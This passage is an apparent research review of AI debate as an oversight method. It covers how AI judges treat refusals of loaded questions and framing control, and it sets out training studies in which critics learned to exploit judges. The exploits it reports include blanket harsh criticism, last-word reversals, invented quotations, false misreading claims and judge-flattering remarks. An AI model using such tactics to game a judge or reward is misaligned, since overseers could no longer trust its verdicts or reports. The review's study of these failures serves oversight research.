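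Wang and colleagues point out that many benchmarks contain far more false presuppositions than ordinary questions do. This matters because a judge's false alarms can outnumber its correct warnings when most questions are fair. Suppose a judge catches 80% of false premises but also rejects 20% of true ones. If 10 out of 100 questions are loaded, the judge flags 8 loaded questions and 18 fair ones. More than two thirds of its warnings are false alarms, and a dishonest debater could use each of them as an excuse not to answer a fair question.

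Researchers can make answers to loaded questions much easier for a model to grade by giving it the relevant facts. The grading prompt in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) states the false presupposition and the correct information, then asks whether the answer dealt with the presupposition. In the hospital debate, such a prompt would state that Southside's surgeons don't lose patients whom Northside's would have saved, so the judge could easily recognise the honest debater's refusal as legitimate.

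A judge in a real debate has no such key, so high agreement between AI and human graders on these benchmarks is weak evidence that an AI judge would recognise a legitimate refusal in a debate.

### How people and models rate refusals

Users strongly dislike refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users choose which of two models' answers they prefer. According to Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, Pasch found that refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's win rate from 36% to 8%.

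That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of the request, since users who ask for something harmful may differ from other users. Kireyev tried to separate them by using the randomness in models' answers, so that the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. He had precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect, though in one, users seemed slightly more likely to continue after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users trying the same request again.

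People may even prefer a false answer to none. In the user study *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. Explaining refusals raised satisfaction with them, from an average of 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were infrequent. Dissatisfied users may still believe that a refusal was honest, so these ratings don't directly show how people would judge a debate. But a judge trained on people's preferences may learn to share them.

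AI judges' preferences can differ from those of humans, however. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared how users and AI judges rate ethical refusals, where the model says that helping might cause harm, and technical refusals, where it says that it lacks something it needs, such as current data. AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favorably than users did, which Pasch calls a moderation bias. There was no such difference for technical refusals.

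An ethical refusal withholds an answer that may well exist, whereas an honest debater who rejects a loaded question by saying "Southside doesn't lose such patients" gives the judge information and implies that the question has no true direct answer. The leniency that Pasch found might come from safety training, which teaches models to give ethical refusals themselves. If so, there is little reason to expect AI judges to be equally lenient towards a debater who disputes a factual premise.

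The bias could even help the dishonest side. If the honest debater asks for the death rate among Northside's high-risk patients, the opponent could reply that it would be irresponsible to discuss the deaths of vulnerable people. A human judge would probably see this as a dodge, but an AI judge might give the opponent credit for being careful, and so penalise evasion too little. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

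Models' refusals also contain few examples of politely correcting a premise. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the reasons given in 3,200 responses and found that most models justify refusals on ethical grounds, which shifts the blame onto the user. A debater that refused this way would call the opponent's question improper, but the judge needs to know that its premise is false.

How a model refuses matters a lot to people. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the type of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. People preferred general information without dangerous details to a flat refusal, but reward models, which score answers during training, undervalued these partial answers. An honest debater's best reply to a loaded question also goes beyond refusal, because it rejects the premise and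 then gives the relevant figures. People might rate such a reply higher than an AI judge would.

There is less evidence about hedged answers. Sathyanathan and colleagues' models seldom stayed neutral in their own answers, even when a claim was only partly true. A judge with the same tendency may be quick to decide that one debater is entirely right, which would disadvantage an honest debater who says a claim is partly true. But a model that is too decisive in its own answers can still recognise appropriate caution in another's.

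### Can models tell a dodge from an answer?

Interviews with politicians can directly test whether models notice evasion. SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, included a task on political evasion in 2026. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), an entry in the competition, describes the data as 3,756 questions and answers from 287 White House interview transcripts. Programs first had to classify each reply as a clear reply, a clear non-reply, or an ambivalent reply that can be understood in several ways. In a second subtask, they had to choose among nine more specific labels.

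The organisers scored entries by macro-F1. For each category, F1 combines the share of a program's labels that are correct with the share of relevant cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores, so rare categories count as much as common ones. A program that labelled every reply in the training data "ambivalent" would be right 59% of the time but score only about 0.25.

The best of 41 submissions to the first subtask scored 0.89 and the median was 0.72, according to *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026). Some systems were built for the task, but general language models also did well. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) combined several prompted models and scored 0.80, better than its specially trained classifiers. The same approach scored only 0.59 on the nine labels.

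The human annotators also disagreed at times, scoring 0.64 for the three categories and 0.48 for the nine labels on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that its system mostly confused ambivalent replies with clear ones, as the annotators had. So models can recognise many dodges from a transcript, but they have the most trouble with the borderline cases that also divide people.

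This ability would help the honest side when its opponent changes the subject. But none of the nine labels is for rejecting a question's premise. The clear non-replies listed in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) are declining to answer, claiming ignorance and asking for clarification. Ambivalent replies include dodging, deflection and partial answers. The only label for a clear reply is "explicit".

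One annotator could reasonably label "They don't lose such patients" explicit, because it says plainly what the debater believes, and another could label it a deflection, because it doesn't give the reason the question asked for. A judge trained on these labels to detect evasion would have no separate category for a legitimate refusal, and high scores on the task don't show which label it would assign to one.

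The organisers also split multi-part questions and labelled the reply to each part separately. This is sensible for interviews, where politicians often answer only the easiest part. But if a dishonest debater asks four questions that share a false premise, and the opponent corrects the premise once, a judge who scores each question separately could record one answer and three dodges.

### Judges' own opinions and the last word

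Some of these habits are tested together in experiments where models judge debates without being trained for the task. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones about mathematics, code, logic and images. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks than in experiments where the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. When the judge can already see the relevant material, an opponent has to contribute better reasoning, not just missing facts.

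*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether speaking order affects an AI judge. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. In one version, both debaters wrote at the same time. In the other, the second debater read the first one's argument before replying in each of three rounds, which also gave it the last word.

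The judge strongly favored the second speaker in five of the six model pairings. This suggests that a debater can't control an AI judge just by framing the debate first, at least when the opponent can reply every time. But a dishonest debater who speaks last could accuse the honest side of dodging, and the honest side couldn't respond. The experiment doesn't separate the advantage of having the last word from that of seeing the opponent's argument first.

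The judge's own views also seemed to affect its decisions. When several pairs of models debated the same question simultaneously, the judge chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average, whoever was arguing for it. Some positions may have been easier to defend. But if the judge was relying on its own view, a frame that supports that view would mislead it more easily than one that contradicts it.

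Carro and colleagues then asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare individual arguments. It tended to rate arguments as clearer and more relevant when debaters argued against their own beliefs, even though debaters won less often in those cases. A judge that scores each side for relevance may therefore reward different arguments from a judge that only picks a winner. The debate questions have no established answers, so the experiment can't show which kind of judge is more accurate.

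### Does the judge check a critique or just believe it?

Elasky and colleagues used tasks with right answers. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. After further turns from both, a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The consultancy condition had no critic.

The critic helped in three of five pairings. An AI reviewer also read transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and noted whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as running through the code with an example:

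| Strong model / judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

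In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. The judge tended to summarise what the two models had said, treating it as testimony. In one case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge replied with a table that listed a special rule for zero, which the program didn't have, and endorsed the program with 99% confidence.

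The most direct evidence on framing comes from the logic puzzles, in which a model sees examples of colored grids changing according to a hidden rule and must apply the rule to a new grid. Elasky and colleagues say a judge "inherits" a frame when it accepts the proposer's rule and checks the solution against that rule instead of the puzzle. One consultant claimed that each quarter of the new grid was a copy or mirror image of the original. The judge confirmed rows the consultant had already checked, then accepted the solution. If it had tried the rule on one of the puzzle's own examples, it would have seen that the rule was false.

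The AI reviewer found this pattern in 89% to 100% of the cases where judges accepted wrong solutions to these puzzles. No person checked the reviewer's labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The proposers were also making honest mistakes, not trying to deceive anyone. Still, the judges made the same kind of error as a hospital judge who confirms the 1.9% figure without asking whether it measures safety.

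Adding a critic made these errors less common. The Gemini judge accepted 22 wrong solutions out of 120 after consultancy and 10 after debate. For the Opus judge, the number fell from 33 to 22 out of 119. The critics endorsed 10 and 24 wrong solutions, almost the same numbers as the judges, and the reviewer found that they too had usually adopted the proposer's frame. So in many of the remaining errors, probably nobody argued for a different frame. An opponent required to disagree would always object, but the objection may be a bad one if the opponent doesn't understand what is wrong with the frame.

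Letting a proposer defend a solution unopposed could make judges perform worse. In a later update with mathematics problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared judges who saw only the solution with judges who also read the proposer's defense of it. The defense lowered macro-F1 in all three pairings, from 0.641 to 0.535, 0.750 to 0.682 and 0.625 to 0.541. The team's reading of transcripts suggests that the extra speeches led judges to agree with wrong solutions.

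The update also raises doubts about how much the successful judges were checking. The judge in the stronger Qwen pairing identified 87.5% of the relevant cases (its recall) when the critic was right, but 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Critics are more likely to be wrong about hard problems, which judges also find hard, so this comparison exaggerates the critic's influence. Elasky and colleagues still conclude that the judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion much of the time, although they had been instructed to verify the solution themselves.

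This may be consistent with the high rates of checking in the table, since those rates cover only correct verdicts and a judge can write out a check that happens to confirm what the critic said. When the proposer and critic wrote at the same time, the judge always read the critic's speech second. If AI judges favor the second speech even when neither speaker has seen the other's argument, some of the critic's influence may have come from this order.

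One commenter on the update objected that the critic was free to agree, so the experiment tested "a scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debate. The team agreed that their version was not adversarial. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 is higher for judges who accept and reject about equally often. For example, if half the solutions are right, a judge who accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. The team replied with accuracy results, which also improved with debate, by about 11 percentage points on both sets of logic puzzles and by 7.6 points for the stronger Qwen pairing on code.

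The first objection matters more here. No speaker in these debates had to defend an answer it knew was wrong, and both speakers could win, so they had little reason to ask loaded questions or accuse each other of evasion. The results are therefore evidence about framing but not about the evasion penalty.

### Are AI judges better or worse than people?

An AI judge is probably better than a person at noticing that a reply doesn't answer the question. It can compare every reply with its question, whereas many of the listeners in Rogers and Norton's experiments forgot what the moderator had asked. This makes it harder for a dishonest debater to dodge a question, but the judge will also notice every refusal by the honest debater. Whether it penalises a refusal as evasion then depends on whether it recognises the question's false premise.

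On familiar subjects, a well-chosen AI judge may spot a loaded premise better than most people because it knows more. Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments suggest that many AI judges already knew the facts under debate. But the judge loses this advantage when only the debaters know the facts, as with the two hospitals' records. It then has to decide whom to believe, and there is no good evidence that models treat a justified refusal more fairly than people do.

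Framing control looks more dangerous with AI judges than with human ones. AI judges can do the arithmetic for equally ill patients faster than a person, but the logic puzzles suggest that even fairly capable models often check a solution within the frame they are given. Weaker models may hardly check at all. Human judges also make different mistakes from one another, so a frame that misleads one may not mislead the next. If a single model judges every debate, a frame that misleads it once will probably work again.

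## Does training debaters to win teach them to exploit the judge?

Critics learned to exploit the judge in both of the main debate training studies of 2026, although one team largely stopped this by limiting how much the critics could write. The models' solutions still became more accurate in both studies.

### Why training is a harder test

Training can greatly increase the effect of a bias that hardly matters in an ordinary debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured some modest biases in people. They used language models to write debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, to use professional jargon, to contain logical fallacies, or to exploit people's attachment to the first information they hear. Each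 of 369 people judged one debate.

On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that received it, whichever suspect that side accused. The estimates for the four tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was precise enough to show that its tactic works by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so a typical long or jargon-filled speech may have less effect.

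Now suppose that 1% of a debater's speeches use a tactic that wins 58.6% of the time, while its other speeches win 50%. The tactic changes fewer than one verdict in a thousand, so nobody would notice it in an experiment. But if each round of training makes each kind of speech more common in proportion to how often it wins, then after t rounds

odds of using the tactic = (1/99) × (0.586/0.5)ᵗ.

The debater uses the tactic in half its speeches after 29 rounds and in 99% of them after 58. Real training is messier, and an opponent may learn to counter the tactic, but a small bias in the judge can still make the tactic a debater's main strategy.

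A tactic that exploits the judge also carries over easily from one question to the next. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on a fifth of their mathematics problems, it learned to exploit the judge sooner. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors on many questions, whereas each problem takes different mathematics to solve.

### Early debate training

The first attempts gave little sign that debaters were exploiting the judge or refuting each other. Anthropic (2023) had trouble getting models to engage with their opponents at all. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain from training. Training a small model to debate reading questions against copies of itself made a judge who couldn't see the story 4 percentage points more accurate. The debaters had learned to quote almost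 twice as much of the story. Consultants given similar training mostly repeated themselves and didn't make the judge more accurate.

Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading a case for each answer from writers who hadn't seen each other's arguments. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing evidence for both answers, and very little from the debaters' replies to each other. An honest debater needs those replies to correct a misleading frame, so this gain is weak evidence that debate protects against framing control.

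### Harsh criticism of correct solutions

Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater an answer. In 2026, Wells and colleagues let the models choose their own, as the 2018 proposal intended. A proposer solved a mathematics problem, a critic attacked the solution, and a judge decided whether to accept it. A longer version added a reply from the proposer and a second turn for the critic, so the critic spoke last in both versions. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. The judge was either the same model or the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

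The proposer's solutions became more accurate during training. With the smaller judge, they ended up more accurate than when the judge read solutions without a critic, but less accurate than when the true answers determined the reward. In the longer version, however, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The same happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

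The transcripts showed why. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, whether or not it contained a mistake. In the longer version, it often began by agreeing that the solution looked right, then reversed itself in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

The comparison between debate and consultancy is uncertain because the published results come from one random seed and the team had put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. The evidence for the critic's behavior is stronger, because Kenton and colleagues saw something similar in a separate project.

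### Does it matter if the critic is dishonest?

It may seem odd that solutions improved while the judge got worse. Let a be the chance that the judge accepts a correct solution and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A proposer who is right with probability p then wins with probability

ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p.

A debater wins more often by being right more often, as long as a correct solution's chance of winning (a) is greater than a wrong one's (b). Suppose harsh criticism cuts a from 90% to 50% and b from 20% to 10%. If 80% of solutions are correct, the judge's error rate rises from 12% to 42%, but a correct solution is still five times as likely to win as a wrong one.

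Kenton and colleagues accept this trade. After training, they keep only the solver's first answer and discard everything the critic wrote. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as forcefully as possible regardless of the facts, and say it may even lie, as long as the solver ends up correct and honest.

That argument works if criticism harms all correct answers about equally. Suppose a question has a false premise, and the right response is to say so. If the judge accepts that response 15% of the time and a confident wrong answer 25% of the time, training will teach the solver to stop pointing out false premises. Its accuracy on ordinary questions could rise at the same time, so the loss would not show up in its average accuracy.

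A dishonest critic also matters more when people read the debate to make up their own minds, since they see the critic's claims directly. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the same model plays both critic and solver. Habits it learns as a critic might affect its answers as a solver, though the experiments didn't test for this.

### Is asking for a complete proof framing control?

The critic in Wells and colleagues' experiment also kept telling the judge that the solution fell short of a complete proof. A solution to a competition problem can reach the right answer by sound reasoning and still leave out steps. If the judge evaluates completeness instead of whether the answer is right, almost any solution can fail. The critic doesn't have to say anything false about the missing steps, just as the Northside debater doesn't have to lie about the 1.9%.

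This is the clearest sign of framing control in any of the training studies, but two things complicate it. Wells and colleagues asked the judge to assess the quality of the solution, but they counted only the final answer. The judge could therefore reasonably consider completeness, and the critic took advantage of a vague instruction. The critic also used a lot of emotive language, which the team thought the weaker judge couldn't resist. To separate the effect of the frame from that of the emotive language, someone would have to give the judge the same demand for a complete proof in a neutral tone.

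The late reversal depends on the last-mover advantage, the benefit of speaking when nobody can reply. A debater who falsely accused an opponent of dodging would benefit from it too.

### Debate with a stronger model

Kenton and colleagues used harder competition problems and a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both solver and critic. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The researchers compared debate with training in which the judge read the solution alone, and with training on the true answers:

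| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | With further training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward kept rising |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Adding a critic closed 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. The gain is only about 2 points, and it is based on three runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run with the true answers. The stability is more important, because on a task without an answer key, nobody would know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

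The researchers measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and around 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

Without a critic, the model learned to sound authoritative and to add remarks that imitated an approving judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained these remarks. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

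One of these solutions also shows how a misleading breakdown can win. In the problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile one at a time, in order, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch, a colleague learns only that the secretary has already typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon.

The model assumed that letter 9 arrives next and that the secretary types it first after lunch. The only unknown is then which of the first seven letters are still on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. The judge checked this count and accepted the answer. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might type it later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the total is 704.

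The judge had checked the arithmetic within the model's frame but not the frame itself. A critic could have exposed the error in one sentence by pointing out that the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch.

### What the restrained critic learned

In the debates, the critic often pointed out real gaps in the solution. It also complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. These complaints sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. Like the demand for a complete proof, they change what a solution has to do to count as correct, but this judge was harder to sway.

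Telling the critic to be honest had no lasting effect. The standard prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, and early in training the critic often did. But each concession lowered its reward, and by late training it rarely conceded. The critic ended up behaving the same way when it was told only to make the strongest case against the solution.

When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to write convincing wrong answers, the reward gradually led it back to solving the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. They suspect that being right was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge. The result supports the original hope for debate, at least where the judge can check much of the reasoning.

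The judge's ability made a large difference. In runs where the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic relied mainly on bluffs, including made-up quotations and false claims that the solver had misread the question. The judge often believed them. Falsely claiming that someone misread the question is close to falsely accusing them of dodging it, because in both cases the critic tells the judge that the answer doesn't address what was asked.

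Giving the solver a rebuttal kept the weakened judge's verdicts more accurate and made the solutions nearly as good as those from training with the normal judge and a single critique. But the solver's rebuttals also turned accusatory and emphatic, so the debate did not become more honest.

### Length and the cost of limiting it

Before Kenton and colleagues limited how much the critic could write, its critiques grew longer and longer, and it soon won on almost every problem. In their account of the project, they also report that the solver's accuracy collapsed. They believe that a trained critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it, and they attribute part of the critic's advantage to seeing the solution before choosing an attack.

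Many AI judges have a length bias: they favor longer text even when the extra words add nothing. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested this by padding answers with generic, harmless text. On its measure of the bias, a very small model scored 0.547 and the strongest judges about 0.13. Stronger judges are therefore less exploitable, but still biased. Taking several votes from one model doesn't fix this, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

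The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over, and the solver reached similar accuracy with each. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. A short critique could still be decisive. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the solver claimed that an expression reaches its minimum at a certain value. The critic replied that an equation that must have three positive roots has only one real root at that value, and the judge correctly rejected the solution.

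Not every objection is so compact. Kenton and colleagues warn that the limits can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error clearly, even when a longer explanation would help the judge. This is a particular problem for a debater who has to unpack a false premise. The question about Southside's surgeons takes 11 words, and the short refusal that gave both hospitals' death rates takes 28:

| Word limit | Loaded questions that fit | Refusals with reasons that fit |
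| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 9 | 3 |
| 150 | 13 | 5 |

A word limit also stops a dishonest debater from asking 30 loaded questions, and the ratio of questions to refusals stays roughly the same. But if the limit is 50 words, an honest debater who answers one loaded question has only 22 words left to present its own comparison.

Whether word limits hurt the honest or the dishonest debater more depends on their roles. Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques and rebuttals but not of the opening solution. Under these rules, a dishonest solver could set out a misleading frame at any length, while an honest critic would have at most 150 words to rebut it. An honest solver would be better off, because it could explain the right comparison in its opening, before anyone asked a loaded question.

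Knowing the truth may not be enough for an honest critic to persuade the judge. In a separate experiment, critics trained on the true answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its votes may have been too random, for the critic to learn from them.

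### Why did the two studies get different results?

Both teams trained models on mathematics with a judge that the training didn't change, but their experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems | Mostly within the model's reach at the start | Hard enough to leave room for improvement |
| Model's private reasoning | At most 768 tokens, or short pieces of text | Much less restricted |
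| Critic's length | No special limit | 50 to 150 words |
| Last word | Critic | Critic, or solver in the longer version |
| What the judge assessed | Quality of the solution | Whether the final answer was right |
| Judge's verdicts during training | Much less accurate in the longer version | Stable for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. If a solver is right 95% of the time, a critic facing a faultless judge can win only 5% of debates. To win more, it has to get the judge to reject correct solutions. If the solver is right 75% of the time, the critic has five times as many real mistakes to find, so it can win more debates through honest criticism.

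That probably explains part of the difference, but the limit on the length of critiques looks at least as important. Kenton and colleagues had the same trouble with harder problems and stronger models before they imposed the limit. In both studies, then, critics learned to exploit the judge when the length of their critiques was not limited.

The judge's instructions may matter too. Kenton and colleagues told the judge that only the final answer counted, which left the critic less room to argue for another standard. This could be why complaints about wording rarely won a majority, but neither team varied the instructions to test this. The rule also means the judge can't reject a solution just because its reasoning is flawed. The final answer might still be right, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself.

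Carro and colleagues discuss both studies and call debate training promising, but they consider preventing exploitation of the judge an open challenge. Having the models cooperate may not solve this problem, since *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2026) describes "debate hacking" among models that seek consensus as well as among models that compete.

### Does the critic need training?

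If training makes critics dishonest, researchers might do better to train only the solver. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, explored this in 2026 without training any models. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. They then calculated what would happen if a debater made n attempts and used the one the judge rated highest.

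If the judge ranks N solutions from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance of choosing the one ranked r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

If a debater picks at random from 50 solutions, the judge's favorite comes up 2% of the time in one attempt, 18% in 10, and 33% in 20. If that favorite is a wrong solution that fools the judge, a debater given more attempts wins more often even though it is right less often.

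On programming problems without a critic, more attempts led to less accurate solutions. Adding a critic reversed this effect, but choosing the critic's most effective attempts brought no significant further gain. A rebuttal improved accuracy on programming problems and grid puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. The main experiments covered 28 questions, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit from a better critic.

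Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. The two findings may be compatible, because choosing the best of 20 attempts is much weaker than a full training run, in which a solver has time to discover what a fixed critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a better critic may start to help only once the solver has learned to exploit an ordinary one.

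An experiment in *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Other programs chose which four of an image's 36 squares the judge saw. As a consultant got better at persuading a fixed judge, the answers it chose became less accurate on all six sets of images. Accuracy in debate stayed about the same, but it was hardly higher than with a consultant that had no skill at choosing squares. The opponent therefore limited the damage from persuasion but added little insight. When the judge also learned from the debates, debate was only about as good as consultancy.

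The same work points out that criticizing is easy when the critic doesn't have to defend an answer of its own. The critics in both of the main training studies had no answer to defend. In the hospital debate, by contrast, the dishonest debater has to argue that Northside is safer, so its opponent can attack that argument. Critics who only attack may therefore exploit the judge more than debaters who each defend a rival answer would.

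### When the debaters don't learn

Researchers have also trained models on a version of debate designed to handle obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that nobody can find. In prover–estimator debate, a prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the subclaim where the estimator's probability seems most wrong, and the process repeats until a trusted checker can decide the question. The estimator doesn't have to find the hidden error, as long as its probabilities are well calibrated.

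Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this on reading questions with small Llama models. They conclude that the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. But the results mostly show models that failed to learn, so they are poor evidence of judge hacking. The prover hardly changed during training, its reward stayed close to zero or below, and the estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%.

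In a sample debate, the prover's first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, and the next had little to do with the first. Guan and Hou hadn't rewarded the prover for breaking claims down properly. Here the result was just incoherent, but a more capable prover could use the same freedom to frame the debate misleadingly, choosing a breakdown that looks sensible but leaves out what matters.

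### Questions without an answer key

All these experiments used tasks with checkable answers because the researchers needed them to measure accuracy. Such answers probably make it harder for debaters to control the framing. Debaters may argue about completeness or wording in a mathematics problem, but the judge still has a definite final answer to assess. Kenton and colleagues expect that persuasive but unsound arguments would be harder to recognise on subjects without definite answers.

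The experiments also provide almost no evidence about the evasion penalty, because the debaters didn't cross-examine each other and nobody recorded how the judge treated an honest refusal.

Kenton and colleagues told the solver that every problem could be solved. Without a critic, it still learned to declare some problems flawed, and the judge often rewarded it. These false objections were the closest thing to a refusal, and the solver made them only occasionally in the debates. That is an improvement when every problem is sound, because each such objection is a dodge. But a solver that never meets a flawed question in training has no reason to learn to tell a dodge from a legitimate refusal, and may stop making either.

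## Which rules and judges could reduce the two failures, and how could they be tested?

Several rules could make it safer to refuse a loaded question or harder to impose a misleading frame, but nobody has tested them against either failure in AI debates. Dishonest debaters could also abuse each rule. For example, a debater with the right to challenge false premises could use it to stall whenever the opponent asks a good question.

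### Ruling on a question before anyone answers it

In an American court, a lawyer can object that a question assumes facts not in evidence. The judge rules on the objection before the witness answers. If the judge upholds it, the other lawyer has to drop the question or establish the missing fact first, so the witness doesn't have to choose between a false admission and a refusal that looks evasive.

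A debate could have a referee to rule on such objections. The referee should not be the debate's judge, just as in a jury trial the judge rules on objections and the jury decides the facts. Jurors usually hear an improper question even when the objection to it succeeds, but in a written debate the software could delete the question before the debate's judge reads the transcript. The debate's judge would then never see the question about patients whom Northside's surgeons would have saved.

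The referee often won't know whether a premise is true, but can check whether the respondent has accepted it. Under a simple version of the rule, a question may assume only what the respondent has already accepted, and the questioner has to ask about anything else separately.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a narrow rule like this would work better than asking the referee whether a question is fair. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) examined how human judges and the model GPT-4o decided which US state's law applied to a case. Legal errors, especially GPT-4o's, clustered where the law set a flexible standard instead of a fixed rule. Standards allowed plausible but wrong reasoning to pass for a faithful reading of the law, and a dishonest debater would try to supply such reasoning. Newer models would probably make fewer of these errors.

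A debater could abuse the right to object by disputing every premise. If each side has ten questions, the opponent would have to use five to establish premises and would have only five left for what it wanted to know. The honest debater would lose questions this way too, so the rules need to penalize objections.

### A challenge with a stake

Challenging a premise could be a separate scored move, with a stake like the recursion payments in the physics trials. The debater would have to quote the premise and say what is true instead, so complaining that a question is provocative wouldn't qualify. The result of the challenge would affect the debater's reward but wouldn't count as evidence about which hospital is safer.

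Suppose the stake is one point, which the challenger wins if the judge upholds the challenge and loses otherwise. If the judge upholds it with probability q, and escaping the question is worth v points, then

expected gain = q(1 + v) − (1 − q).

With a judge who is right 80% of the time, an honest challenge gains 0.6 points on average, even if escaping the question is worth nothing. A bluff loses 0.6 points on average if escaping is worth nothing, but it becomes profitable when the value of escaping, v, is above 3. Doubling the stake raises this threshold to 6, but it also makes honest challenges riskier on premises the judge understands poorly. If the judge would uphold an honest challenge only 40% of the time, the challenger loses an average of 0.2 points with the original stake and 0.4 with the doubled one, not counting any gain from escaping the question.

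Researchers could also limit the number of challenges. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, describes a related idea for debates in which Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Bob may replace the human judge's answers with his own on up to a small share, ε, of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds despite errors on any such share of questions.

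It is hard to decide which questions to count. People may be right about nearly all the questions they normally face, but trained debaters can steer the debate towards strange ones that people get wrong. A commenter also pointed out that Bob could use his whole allowance on the topic under debate. With ε at 1%, a dishonest debater could overrule every answer about the risk of heart surgery, because questions about it make up far less than 1% of all questions. For premise challenges, a limit per debate would be safer than a limit across all debates.

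It is also hard to know how generous the limit should be. The post's author suggests raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lowering it a little. Researchers could set the number of challenges the same way, by allowing more until debates stop reaching the main question. This keeps debates useful but doesn't guarantee enough challenges for an honest debater whose opponent asks many loaded questions.

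### Separate breakdowns at the start

In the physics trials, each side already had to open with its own breakdown of the problem, but the researchers didn't report how much this helped.

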